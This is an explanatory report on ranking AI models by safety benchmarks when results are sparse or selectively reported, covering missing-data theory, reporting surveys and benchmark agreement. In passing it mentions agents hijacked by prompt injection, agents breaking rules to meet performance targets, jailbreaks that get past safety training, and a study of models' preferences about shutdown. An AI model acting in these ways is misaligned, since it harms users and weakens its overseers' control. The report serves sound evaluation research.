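# Ranking AI models when safety evaluations are incomplete and selectively reported

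## What goes wrong when models are ranked on different tests

A safety benchmark measures how often an AI model behaves harmfully, using a fixed set of prompts or tasks and a rule for grading the responses. SimpleSafetyTests, one of the simplest, has short prompts about self-harm, physical harm and child sexual abuse. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Safety* (2024), a collection of such benchmarks, gives "How can I make a bomb?" as an example. A refusal counts as safe and bomb-making instructions count as unsafe, and the score is the percentage of unsafe responses.

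*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 166 (79%) rely mainly or entirely on pass/fail rates. Others give partial credit. Naphade's *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), which tests whether models refuse requests that government or company policies count as risky, gives 1 for a refusal, 0.5 for a partial or evasive answer and 0 for full compliance. A few benchmarks give a grade instead of a number. In MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, a system is graded "Good" if it gives 0.5 to 1.5 times as many violating responses as a reference system.

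A model that scores 95% safe on a benchmark gave acceptable answers to 95% of its prompts, according to a grader that is usually a second language model (the "judge"). The score doesn't measure how often the model does harm in ordinary use, because ordinary users don't send the benchmark's prompts in the benchmark's proportions. Yu and colleagues illustrate this with Claude 3 Haiku, an old Anthropic model, which refused 97.8% of self-harm prompts and 95.1% of hateful ones. Those rates are close, but hateful requests are also almost three times as common in a large collection of real chats. When each failure rate is multiplied by how common the request is, a user is about six times as likely to run into the hateful failure as the self-harm one.

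Ranking models only requires scores that put them in the right order. Even a crude score can do this if every model was given the same test, but usually they weren't all given the same one.

### The score matrix and what a ranking should estimate

To compare many models, an analyst puts the results in a score matrix, a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Most of the cells are empty. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) compiled public scores from release announcements, technical reports and leaderboards for 188 models and 316 benchmarks, which mostly test ability rather than safety. Of the 59,408 cells, 4,493 held a result, a fill rate of 7.6%.

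The fill rate depends a lot on who does the testing. *Balance of Benchmarks* (Lin and Lin, 2026) compares two tables of scores. The scores that developers reported for their own releases filled 10.3% of a table with 148 benchmarks, while those from Artificial Analysis, an independent evaluator, filled 64.2% of a table with 14. Part of that gap is probably because a shorter list is easier to complete.

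Here, the correct ranking orders models by the average score each would get if it took every benchmark in the matrix. Sometimes an organisation runs every test on every model, so the plain average gives this ranking and nothing has to be estimated. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* describes how the nonprofit itself runs six tests for risky behaviour on leading models, averages the results and ranks the models on a scale from 0 to 100.

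This target changes if someone adds or removes a column, and it averages qualities that don't have to go together. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, analysed eight safety benchmarks across 192 models and found that three separate factors explain most of the differences: how strictly a model refuses, how truthful it is, and how it handles harm that depends on context. Two models with the same average could therefore be safe in quite different ways. Still, a fixed target provides the correct answer needed to check a ranking in the following example.

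### Four models on four benchmarks

This hypothetical example has four models, A to D, and four benchmarks that measure the percentage of safe responses. The table gives every score, with unpublished scores in parentheses.

| Model | Benchmark 1 | Benchmark 2 | Benchmark 3 | Benchmark 4 | True average | Published average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (96) | 90 | 80 | 70 | 84 | 80 |
| B | 92 | 86 | 76 | 66 | 80 | 80 |
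| C | 88 | 82 | (72) | (62) | 76 | 85 |
| D | 84 | (78) | (68) | (58) | 72 | 84 |
| All four models | 90 | 84 | 74 | 64 | 78 | |

Suppose also that the gaps have innocent causes. Benchmark 1 is old, and A's developer no longer runs it. The developers of C and D had little money for testing and stopped early.

The true order, from strongest to weakest, is A, B, C, D. But averaging the published scores puts C first with 85, D second with 84, and A and B tied for last with 80. A and B tie even though A beats B by 4 points on each of the three benchmarks both took.

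No score in the table is wrong, and nobody has hidden anything. The difficulty of the benchmarks does all of the damage. The bottom row shows that the four models average 90 on benchmark 1 and only 64 on benchmark 4. Each model sits at a fixed distance from that row: A is always 6 points above it, B is 2 above, C is 2 below and D is 6 below. So a published average is really a sum of two things:

published average = the model's distance from the row + the average of the row over the tests it published

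For D this is −6 + 90 = 84. For A, whose three benchmarks average 74, it is 6 + 74 = 80. A is 12 points safer than D, but D's published test was 16 points easier than A's, so D finishes 4 points ahead. (The same arithmetic also points to a way out: an additive fit, which estimates one number per model and one per benchmark, recovers the right order from the ten published cells, as network meta-analysis will show.)

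Real benchmarks may differ even more than the example suggests. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested the same 13 open models on several well-known safety benchmarks that all base their harm categories on AI providers' usage policies. The average unsafe score was 0.20 on JailbreakBench, 0.21 on StrongREJECT, 0.57 on HarmEval and 0.97 on ForbiddenQuestions. A typical model from this group would look about 80% safe if its developer published only the JailbreakBench result, but about 3% safe if the developer published only the ForbiddenQuestions result.

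"Difficulty" here also includes how strictly a benchmark grades answers, as well as how provocative its prompts are. Khan and Hadfield-Menell regraded the models' answers to the ForbiddenQuestions prompts using the other benchmarks' judges and rules. The unsafe rate for the same answers fell from 0.97 to about 0.45 with StrongREJECT's grading and to about 0.12 with JailbreakBench's. JailbreakBench's judge checks for specific harmful details, while the ForbiddenQuestions judge marks almost anything that resembles an answer as unsafe.

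Smaller differences between tests can also flip a ranking. *AIR-BENCH Live* is an updated version of a 2024 benchmark, and on English prompts it is harder by only 0.06 points on average. Qwen3-235B scored 0.73 on the older test and 0.67 on the newer one, while DeepSeek V3.2 scored 0.69 and 0.49. Qwen is safer on both tests, but if its developer had published only the newer result and DeepSeek's only the older one, DeepSeek would lead by 0.69 to 0.67.

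### Three quick repairs

The usual practice is still to average whatever scores are available. Himmi, Irurozki and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Robust NLP System Evaluation*, called the mean the default choice for combining scores. Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026), in *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models*, similarly complain that standard methods rely on average accuracy and ignore how much test items differ. An analyst who notices the problem will probably try one of three simple fixes.

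One option is to drop every model with a gap, which statisticians call a complete-case analysis. In the example this leaves only B, with no other model to rank it against. Another option is to keep all the models and use only the benchmarks that every model took. In the example there are none, since benchmark 1 lacks a score for A, benchmark 2 lacks one for D, and benchmarks 3 and 4 lack scores for both C and D.

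Real matrices behave in a similar way. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) uses a table of 39 models and 14 benchmarks. Only 19 of the models have scores on all five core benchmarks, and leaving out GPQA Diamond, one of the newer tests, adds only three more. Zeng and Papailiopoulos used a looser rule that required at least 20 scores per model and 12 per benchmark. That cut 188 models to 41, and more than half of the remaining cells were still empty. They write that a fixed panel of benchmarks is "essentially never fully observed" in their data.

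Dropping incomplete data can be fine if there is very little of it. *SlopBench* (2026), which measures repetitive AI writing and not safety, is missing 1.15% of its outputs. Rescoring its eighteen models on only the scenarios they all completed did not change the top or bottom of the ranking. It moved seven models in the middle, each within its published range of plausible ranks. It doesn't follow that dropping incomplete data is fine when 92% of the results are missing.

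The remaining fix is to count a missing result as zero. It is reasonable that developers shouldn't benefit from not testing, but the resulting averages mostly measure how many tests each developer ran. In the example, the averages become 80 for B, 60 for A, 42.5 for C and 21 for D. A, the safest model, drops to second place because it is missing one result, on the easiest test, and D appears 39 points worse than A when the real difference is 12.

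Rankings based on zero-filling also depend on whether a higher score means safer or less safe. Many benchmarks report the percentage of *unsafe* responses, so zero is a perfect score. Recording the same ten results that way and filling the blanks with zeros gives averages of 4 for D, 7.5 for C, 15 for A and 20 for B. D now looks safest and B looks worst, the reverse of the earlier zero-filled ranking.

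### Why a result is missing

So far the reasons for the gaps haven't mattered, because difficulty was enough to spoil the ranking. For any better method they matter a great deal. The standard way of sorting them goes back to the statistician Donald Rubin: Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, worked out when an analyst can safely ignore the process that made data go missing. Statisticians now distinguish three kinds of missing data. (Rubin's paper didn't contain all of today's vocabulary. As Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013), in *What Is Meant by “Missing at Random”?*, point out, "missing completely at random" does not appear in it.)

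A score is **missing completely at random** if the chance of a blank has nothing to do with any score, seen or unseen. The textbook section *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* gives the example of a weighing scale whose batteries run out. An AI equivalent is a model request that fails because of a random network fault. The 232 outputs missing from *SlopBench* probably don't fit this definition. They all come from three of the eighteen models, and 77 come from one model's workplace-chat tasks, whereas random faults would likely have spread them more evenly.

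Even when scores are missing at random, a simple average is fair only in the long run. In any single table, one model's remaining scores may happen to come from easy tests and another's from hard ones. Himmi and colleagues deleted scores at random from real collections of language-task results and checked how well each method preserved the original ranking. A method that combined rank orders outperformed averaging by more than 10 points of rank correlation, and its advantage was clearest when a moderate share of the scores was missing.

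A score is **missing at random** if the chance of a blank depends only on things the analyst can see. Despite the name, such gaps can follow a very regular pattern. The table in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* has scores in 246 of its 546 cells, and much of the pattern follows the models' release dates. Models from before 2023 have no scores on tests that didn't exist yet, and recent models often have none on old tests that developers have stopped reporting. The table includes release dates, so the data are missing at random if, among models of the same age, the gaps are unrelated to the unseen scores.

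Rubin showed that in this case an analyst can ignore the cause of the gaps when fitting a statistical model by likelihood or Bayesian methods, as long as the parameters that govern the gaps are distinct from those that govern the scores. This doesn't justify using a simple average, because Rubin's result assumes a statistical model that describes the scores properly, and an average doesn't account for how difficult each benchmark is.

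A score is **missing not at random** if the chance that it is missing depends on the unseen score itself, even after accounting for everything visible. Suppose D's developer did have the money for benchmark 4, ran it, got a 58 and left it out of the release notes, but would have published an 85. The blank is now evidence of a bad result. An analyst who predicts the missing score from the published ones, as if the blank had nothing to do with the result, will tend to guess too high.

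The published table would have the same ten numbers and six blanks whether D's developer ran out of money or hid a bad result, so readers can't tell from the scores alone which happened. In the example above, the developers' budgets and habits determined which results went unpublished. A second version, used to analyze selective reporting, will make the missing results depend on the scores themselves.

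## Building the table of results and recording why cells are empty

In the example with models A to D, it is obvious which score goes in each cell. Real results come from leaderboards, papers and release announcements, and two scores that seem to belong in the same cell may come from different tests. Before ranking anything, an analyst has to decide what counts as a result for a model on a benchmark. The analyst should also record whatever is known about why cells are empty, because the right way to treat a blank depends on how it arose.

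### What to record with each score

Take the 82 that C scored on benchmark 2. A complete entry might look like this, with invented details:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model version | C, March 2026 release, reached through the developer's programming interface |
| Settings | Temperature 0 (the least random answers), at most 1,000 tokens (word fragments) per answer |
| Benchmark version | Version 1.1, all 400 prompts, with the judge model named |
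| Score | 82% safe, where higher is safer |
| Who ran it | C's developer |
| Source and date | Release report, 3 March 2026 |

A result published by the model's own developer is first-party, and a result from anyone else is third-party.

*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a similar format for a public database of evaluation results. The paper shows why it is needed with LLaMA 65B, an early Meta model with published scores of both 63.7 and 48.8 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. The model and benchmark names were the same for both scores, but the testers used different software. The 15-point gap between the scores is larger than the 12-point gap between the safest and least safe models in the example.

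The same model can also appear under several names. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), which describes a tool that merges results from many sources, gives the example of "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" and "OpenAI GPT-4". An analyst who misses this will split one model's results across three sparse rows. Merging different versions is probably worse, because an old version's score then ends up in the new version's row, and the developer may have changed the safety training in between. It also helps to know how the tester accessed the model, because the same model can give different answers when different companies host it, and a consumer app may have filters that the API lacks.

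The benchmark entry should name the judge as well, because grading alone can change a score enormously, as Khan and Hadfield-Menell's regrading showed.

Most public results fall far short of this standard. Reuel, Chim and colleagues found that 96.5% of 50,461 combinations of a model, a benchmark and a metric lacked at least one setting needed to rerun the test, and 93.9% lacked the temperature. For the 180 pairs of a model and a benchmark where both the developer and an outsider had reported a result, outsiders gave 16.6% of the basic settings on average and developers gave none. An analyst who insisted on complete entries would have to discard nearly everything, so it is better to keep the score and mark the setting as unknown, without filling in a likely default that would hide the gap.

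Some cells have more than one candidate score. In 181 cases, several organisations had reported the same metric, and in 94 of them the scores differed by more than 5%. Batzner and colleagues keep all of these scores in their database, including both LLaMA scores. A simple score matrix needs one number per cell, so the analyst needs a rule for choosing it, such as taking the most recent third-party result with known settings. The analyst should set this rule before anyone looks at the scores, because otherwise the analyst can pick favourable results, as a developer can.

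### Reason codes for empty cells

An empty cell should have an entry as well, with a short code for why there is no score. Six codes cover most cases.

| Code | When it applies | Can an outsider establish it? |
|---|---|---|
| Never run | Nobody has given the model this test | Rarely, unless the developer says so |
| Run but unpublished | Someone has a result and hasn't released it under the model's name | Sometimes, if a document mentions the test without the score |
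| Refused or cut off | The test ran, but the answers were impossible to score | Only if the tester reports the failures |
| Access denied | A tester wanted to run the test and couldn't get the access it required | Only if the tester or developer says so |
| Model too old | The model was no longer available when the benchmark came out | Usually, from dates |
| Not applicable | The model can't take the test, such as a text-only model on a test with images | Usually, from the model's documentation |

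Outsiders also need a seventh code, "unknown", and they will use it often. In the example, all six blanks are really "never run", but an outsider should code each one "unknown" until a developer explains why it is blank.

The codes are useful because they correspond loosely to the kinds of missing data. If a cell is blank because the model is too old, the score may be missing at random, since the cause is a date that anyone can look up. If someone ran the test but kept the result private, the score could easily be missing not at random. A "not applicable" cell has no unseen score to estimate because the model couldn't take the test, so any number an analyst predicts for it is made up.

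An open model can still be tested on a benchmark released after it, because anyone with a copy of the model can run the test. The code "model too old" should therefore apply only when testers can no longer get the model. Otherwise, the code is "never run" or "unknown".

The clearest cases of "run but unpublished" are results released without model names, which readers can't assign to a row in the table. According to Stanford CRFM, the UK AI Safety Institute published evaluations of five language models without disclosing which models they were. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that the Chinese research institute CAICT evaluated 15 models from three companies in July 2025 and identified high risks, but that most of the reported results are anonymous.

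A developer's silence is weaker evidence. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, writes in its assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 that the developer "did not self-report results for agent security benchmarks". These benchmarks measure how often an attacker can hijack an AI agent, for example with a malicious email. There is no first-party score, but the developer may have run such a test. CAISI then ran its own, so a single table would show CAISI's score and lose the fact that the developer published nothing. This is a good reason to keep first-party and third-party results in separate tables and combine them later.

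"Access denied" is easy to overuse as a reason for an empty cell. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that most third-party evaluations of leading models have not included access to developers' live internal systems. This makes it much harder to check a company's internal safeguards, but evaluators can still send harmful prompts to a public chatbot. Nor does a lack of access show that an evaluator asked for it and was refused. Many cells are probably empty because nobody tried to fill them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a system in which few developers take part, all of them voluntarily, and a small number of specialised private groups and government agencies do the testing.

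In most safety tests, a refusal is the safe answer and gets a score like any other. But if a test asks the model to choose between two options or name a number, a refusal leaves nothing to score. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (Hung, 2026) gives an unusually full account of such blanks. The study measured models' preferences about things like being shut down, so it wasn't a safety test. It asked eight models about 15 outcomes in five question formats, five times each, which makes 3,000 cells.

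Hung couldn't score 158 of the cells, or 5.3%. Five of the eight models had no such gaps. Hermes lost 30.4% of its cells and Claude lost 10.4%, which comes to 114 and 39, and the other five cells belonged to Llama. Hermes hit the limit on answer length in 32.4% of its responses, while no other model did so in more than 0.8%. Claude's problem was a format that asked how much of one outcome it would trade for another. It answered exactly zero every time, which left no differences between outcomes to analyse. (Claude also refused 18.4% of the questions overall.)

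These blanks came from the models' own behaviour, so it would be wrong to treat them as random. Hung's method required a score in every cell, so the main analysis dropped all three models with blanks. This removed 37.5% of the table, although only 5.3% of it was empty. Someone who copied only the final results would see five models and not know that the study had tested eight.

### How full the public record is

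Reuel, Chim and colleagues collected 101,843 results for 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. A score matrix of that size has 5,816 × 635 = 3,693,160 cells. If each result had a cell to itself, the fill rate would be

101,843 / 3,693,160 ≈ 2.8%

The true rate is lower because many results share a cell. A benchmark can have several metrics or subtests, and more than one group may have run it. The results cover 49,865 distinct model-benchmark pairs, so about 1.35% of cells are filled.

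The database of Batzner and colleagues is larger and even emptier. Its 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks make about 50.5 million cells, and in May 2026 it held a little over 200,000 results, enough to fill about 0.4% of them at most. (The two collections overlap, since *Evaluation Cards* takes its results from this database.)

These low fill rates are less alarming than they look. Each obscure model added to a database creates a nearly empty row, so the fill rate can fall even while testing improves. A table of ten leading models might be mostly full inside a database that is 99% empty. The low rate does mean that an analyst has to choose which rows and columns to use before fitting a statistical model, and that choice affects which AI models can be compared.

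Most filled cells also have only one source. In *Evaluation Cards*, 98.2% of the pairs had results from a single party, so there was usually no second result to check a score against. The developer was the only source for just 0.8% of the safety pairs, compared with 15.1% of the pairs for benchmarks of AI agents.

### Who reports safety results

The earliest useful survey, now mostly of historical interest, is a table that Stanford CRFM included with its 2024 release of HELM Safety. It shows which results were already public for 24 prominent models on the collection's five benchmarks, counting reports from the developers and from the benchmarks' creators. Of the 120 cells, 17 had a full result, 94 had nothing, and 9 had a result only for an earlier version of the model. A careful table should mark results from earlier versions as such.

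The full results were also very unevenly distributed. Anthropic's four models had ten, OpenAI's five had six, and the other fifteen models had one between them. One benchmark was a set of attacks that Anthropic had released, and only three models, all Anthropic's, had results on it. CRFM then filled the whole table by running every test itself.

The gap remains for newer models from the largest developers. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of the university's yearly AI Index, compares what developers reported for seven models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5. Developers had reported results for 36 of the 63 cells in its table of nine general-ability benchmarks or benchmark families, but for only 5 of the 63 cells in its table of nine benchmarks for safety, fairness, factuality and manipulation. Claude Opus 4.5 has three of those five results, and GPT-5.2 and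 Mistral 3 Large have one each.

This comparison only counts benchmarks on its list, so a developer that ran a dozen safety tests of its own design would still have an empty column. Stanford HAI acknowledges that the labs test their models internally but rarely report results on shared benchmarks. The 5 out of 63 figure is therefore good evidence that outsiders can't compare these models using developers' reports, but it is a poor measure of how much testing took place.

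For a broader survey, *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) read 186 reports that developers published when they released a model and 248 later sources, 211 of them entirely third-party. They scored each report's detail from 0 to 3 on seven topics, including bias, sensitive content, privacy and environmental costs. A 0 means no evaluation, 1 a vague mention, 2 a result with little explanation, and 3 enough detail to understand the result. First-party reports averaged 0.77 and third-party reports 2.64.

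That gap is partly built into the method. The researchers found outside papers by searching for evaluations on each topic, so an outsider who tested nothing never entered the data as a 0, whereas a developer who tested nothing did. The survey also left out joint reports with groups such as METR and the UK's AI Security Institute, because those covered subjects like biosecurity that weren't among the seven topics. Still, the low first-party average is informative by itself. A typical release report had less than a vague mention per topic. (A score of 1 is also useful for coding blanks, because a sentence like "we check for X" suggests that someone ran a test and didn't publish the number.)

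Scores varied widely by developer and topic. Across all seven topics, Google averaged 1.30, OpenAI 0.74, Anthropic 0.51 and Mistral 0.32. On sensitive content, the topic closest to what safety benchmarks measure, Google scored 2.0, Anthropic 1.33, OpenAI 1.29 and Mistral 0.45. So Anthropic is well behind OpenAI on the overall average, but about level with it on the topic that matters most for a safety ranking.

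xAI's position depends even more on the survey. Its Grok 4.1 has no results at all in either of the AI Index tables. But Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, put xAI among the best developers, with about 80% of the available points for documentation, while most providers got less than 60%. They had language models search for public documents on 50 models and judge how thoroughly each one covered a list of topics. A developer could do well on this measure without using any shared benchmark, and Grok 4.1's documentation does discuss refusals and resistance to attack at length.

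The models in that study lost the most points on deceptive behaviour, hallucinations and child safety. Each topic was worth 4 points per model, or 200 points across all 50. The models lost 148 points on deceptive behaviour, 124 on hallucinations and 116 on child safety, more than half of the points available on each topic.

China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) summarises a Reuters story about a report from the research firm SemiAnalysis. The firm reviewed 857 models released between 2021 and mid-September 2026 by nine Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. It could match published safety results to 31 of the models, and only nine of those had a result at or before launch. It found no safety disclosure of any kind for 813, though the companies may have run tests privately.

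The nine companies average about 95 releases each (857 in total), so the count probably includes many minor versions that a developer wouldn't test separately. The figures show that safety results for Chinese models are scarce, but they include no comparison group, so they can't show how much scarcer those results are than results for American models.

The last survey, *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, traced 519 evaluations that developers cited in 75 system cards, the documents in which they describe a new model's testing. Developers had run about 353 of them (68%) internally. The outside evaluations came from a small, recurring group of organisations, and in some cases the developer had helped to fund the evaluator. A table of results should therefore record who paid for a test as well as who ran it, since "third-party" may suggest more independence than there was.

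This seems to conflict with *Evaluation Cards*, where almost no safety results came from developers alone, but the two studies used different sources. Developers write system cards themselves, while *Evaluation Cards* relies heavily on leaderboards and standard testing software. Even for the same models, a table built from system cards will contain mostly first-party results, and one built from leaderboards will contain mostly third-party results.

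### Unequal coverage and withheld results

These surveys are strong evidence that coverage varies by developer and by topic. A count of blanks can't show whether developers hide results that make them look bad, because it contains no information about the missing scores. Some developers may well do this, and studies of selective reporting can test for it.

A cell may be empty for several innocent reasons, and cost is the most obvious. Mamirov and colleagues point out that thorough documentation takes dedicated staff, and that separate teams who don't coordinate often hold the relevant information. In one of Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues' ten interviews with developers, a nonprofit said it lacked the researchers to do this work. Cost is a much weaker excuse for a large company. SimpleSafetyTests has only 100 prompts, so a company that can report eight ability benchmarks can surely afford to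 run this one too.

Immature tests explain missing results better for some topics than for others. Stanford HAI notes that a fairness measure that suits a hiring tool may not suit medical diagnosis, and there are few reliable ways to measure privacy risks. A developer that doesn't trust a test has a decent reason to leave out the result, whatever the score. This explanation is weaker for tests of whether models refuse harmful requests, since shared tests have existed for years.

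Some results could also be hazardous to publish. If a developer described exactly which steps of making a biological weapon its model can help with, the report might help someone trying to make one. That justifies leaving out the details, although an overall pass rate would usually reveal much less.

We can infer little about missing scores from blank cells, even when the innocent explanations look weak. In environmental reporting, for example, the average detail score for new models fell from 2.25 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 in the same quarter of 2025. Developers clearly knew how to report energy use and emissions, so difficulty can't explain the decline. One interviewee told Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues that "companies don't want to make themselves look bad". This is direct testimony about motive, which blank cells can't provide, but it comes from one person and concerns environmental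 reporting, not safety tests.

The code "run but unpublished" doesn't necessarily mean that a model did badly either. CAICT left the model names off most of its results, and presumably some of the unnamed models did well.

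## Deciding which safety benchmarks can be ranked together

In the example, A and D never took the same benchmark. A published results on benchmarks 2, 3 and 4, and D published only benchmark 1. An analyst can still compare them through B, which took all four. A beat B by 4 points on every benchmark they share, and B beat D by 8 points on benchmark 1, so A should be about 12 points safer than D:

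(A − B) + (B − D) = 4 + 8 = 12

Statisticians call this an indirect comparison. It gives the right answer here because A would also have beaten B by 4 points on benchmark 1. In general, it relies on **transitivity**, the assumption that differences measured on different benchmarks can be added because the benchmarks would rank the models the same way, apart from noise.

Suppose instead that benchmark 4 measures a different risk, which D handles very well, so D's unpublished score is 90 rather than 58. Its true average rises from 72 to 80, level with B and ahead of C, but the ten published scores stay the same. An analyst who fills the gap using D's result on benchmark 1 will still predict 58 and rank D last.

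Paired-comparison models, network meta-analysis and common-scale models are more careful versions of the sum above. In their basic forms, all three use a model's result on one test in place of a missing result on another, so they fail if the tests rank the models differently.

An analyst can partly check this by comparing how two tests rank the models evaluated on both. Spearman's rank correlation is 1 if the tests put the models in the same order, around 0 if the orders are unrelated, and −1 if they are opposite. Kendall's tau has the same range, but it is the share of model pairs that both tests order the same way minus the share they order in opposite ways. A tau of 0.5 means that the tests order 75% of pairs the same way.

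### Tests of different risks

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on four benchmarks. AgentHarm measures whether an agent carries out harmful tasks for its user. AgentDojo and InjecAgent both measure whether hidden instructions can hijack an agent, an attack called prompt injection. ODCV-Bench measures whether an agent breaks ethical or legal rules to hit a performance target.

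They summarised the agreement with Kendall's W, which covers more than two rankings at once. To calculate it, rank the models on each benchmark and add up each model's ranks. If there are m benchmarks and n models, and no ties,

W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

where S is the sum of the squared differences between each model's total and the average total. W is 1 if every benchmark gives the same order, and 0 if all the totals are equal. Four unrelated rankings would give 0.25 on average. Li and colleagues found W = 0.10 with p = 0.94, which means that unrelated rankings would agree at least this much 94% of the time.

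The four tests may still have something in common. One model didn't finish AgentHarm, so W covers only 11 models. With 11 models and four benchmarks, W has to reach about 0.46 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily miss weak agreement. InjecAgent also did little to distinguish the models, because ten of the 11 tied at zero successful attacks. On AgentHarm, ten of the 11 scored between 0.04 and 0.20 on only 50 tasks each, so much of their order is probably noise, which makes rankings disagree even when the tests measure the same thing.

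The AgentDojo results may have a more serious problem. Attacks on GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded 100% of the time on AgentDojo and 0% of the time on InjecAgent. Grok 4.20 was the least safe of the 11 models on the other three tests but the safest on AgentDojo, where 40% of attacks succeeded. Li and colleagues attribute the 100% rates to very capable agents following all instructions, including injected ones. They also note that four of AgentDojo's five simulated workspaces rank the models similarly.

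However, Li and colleagues calculated the attack rate as one minus AgentDojo's "security" score. If that score already counted successful attacks, the column ranks the models backwards, and the workspaces would agree with each other either way. Recalculating W from their rounded scores, with tied models sharing a rank, gives about 0.19 with the column as it stands and about 0.56 with it reversed. The higher figure would be good evidence that the tests do agree. It would be worth checking the column's direction against their released results before citing the study.

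A larger comparison provides better evidence that tests of different risks rank models differently. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models on AgentHarm, InjecAgent and R-Judge, which asks a model to judge whether an agent's recorded behaviour is unsafe. Llama-3.1-8B was the safest of the 18 on AgentHarm, second worst on InjecAgent and worst at recognising harmless records on R-Judge. The median correlation between benchmarks was only 0.22.

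Their study also shows that the correlation between two benchmarks can be misleading when few models have scores on both. The correlation between AgentHarm and R-Judge was −0.64 with seven models but +0.02 with 18. A quarter of the random sets of seven drawn from those 18 had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. Even with 18 models, leaving out a single developer's models could move the estimate anywhere from −0.22 to +0.39. In a sparse table, two benchmarks may well have fewer than seven models in common.

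The ranking also depends on the metric. R-Judge's main score is F1, which combines how many unsafe records a model catches with how often its "unsafe" verdicts are right. A model that answered "unsafe" every time would score 0.69 and beat five of the 21 real models with valid results. Balanced accuracy, which averages performance on safe and unsafe records, gives this strategy only 0.5, but it correlates at 0.71 with MMLU, the test of general knowledge. The share of harmless records that a model recognises as harmless correlates at only 0.16 with MMLU. The same answers could therefore produce three different rankings, some of which would mostly reflect how much the models know.

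### Tests of the same behaviour

Two tests agree much more when they measure nearly the same thing. Wang and colleagues compared AgentHarm with a test of whether models answer forbidden questions when given jailbreak prompts designed to get around safety training. Both measure compliance with harmful requests. After adjusting for general knowledge, their correlation was 0.72 across 19 models, though the uncertainty interval ran from 0.17 to 0.97. The corresponding correlations for InjecAgent and R-Judge were close to zero. In the larger analysis by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both reward refusing harmful requests, had a correlation of 0.89 across 134 models.

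Changing how answers are graded usually affects models' scores more than their order. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, collected six models' answers to 400 HarmBench prompts and had one judge model grade them under 12 differently worded instructions. DeepSeek V3's harmful rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% depending on the wording. But the average tau between the rankings was 0.89, which means that two rankings differed, on average, in the order of fewer than one of the 15 pairs of models. When Zhang also varied the judge model, tau fell to 0.74, which means that about two pairs were ordered differently.

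The disagreements were mostly about models in the middle of the rankings. DeepSeek V3 reliably ranked as the least safe model and MiniMax M2 nearly always ranked as the safest, while GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 often swapped places. Khan and Hadfield-Menell found the same pattern when they combined prompts and graders from different benchmarks. Gemma-2-9B-IT was always among the three safest of their 13 models, and two models with their refusal behaviour deliberately removed were always among the four least safe. A model fine-tuned for finance moved across nine of the 13 positions. This is a problem for buyers, who are more likely to choose between two middling models than between the best and the worst.

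It would be convenient if analysts could simply pool benchmarks with the same label, but labels are a poor guide. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and grouped the tests by what their creators said they measured. Rankings from two tests labelled "refusal" or two labelled "bias" often had correlations near or below zero. (Ability benchmarks agreed much more, which makes missing ability scores easier to predict.)

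The format of a test predicted how closely its rankings agreed with those of other tests better than its label did. For example, one multiple-choice refusal test ranked the models more like other multiple-choice tests than like refusal tests with written answers. Desai and colleagues also found that BBQ, a popular bias benchmark, ranks models more like reasoning tests when scored by accuracy. A model can get BBQ questions wrong through either prejudice or poor reasoning.

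Benchmark results also match more closely for some kinds of harm than for others. Khan and Hadfield-Menell compared benchmarks one category at a time and found average correlations of 0.84 for fraud, 0.85 for adult content and 0.80 for physical harm, but only 0.39 for hate and harassment, 0.37 for political campaigning and 0.29 for privacy. Graders can usually tell whether an answer would help someone commit fraud, but they have a harder time judging whether an explanation of how data breaches expose private information is harmful or educational.

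Even a single benchmark may need to be split. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) finds that HarmBench's score mixes a model's willingness to refuse with how much copyrighted text it has memorised. Zhang's results also suggest treating the copyright prompts separately, since changing the judge's instructions moved that category's overall harmful rate by 39.6 points, compared with at most 5.4 points for any other category.

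These findings conflict less than they seem to. Tests tend to agree when they prompt the same behaviour, collect answers in the same format and define harm similarly, and when the models differ a lot. There is no particular reason to expect tests of separate risks to agree, and the evidence from Wang and colleagues suggests that they often don't.

A sensible procedure is to group benchmarks by behaviour and format before looking at any model's rank, and then check the correlations within each group. The four benchmarks in the example would pass the correlation check, since they all rank the models A, B, C, D. There is no correct cut-off for the correlation. A tau of 0.74 might be high enough to identify the safest and least safe models, but not to separate two in the middle. If too few models have results on two benchmarks, the analyst has to rely on the benchmarks' content. Network meta-analysis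 adds formal consistency tests, but these also need overlapping results.

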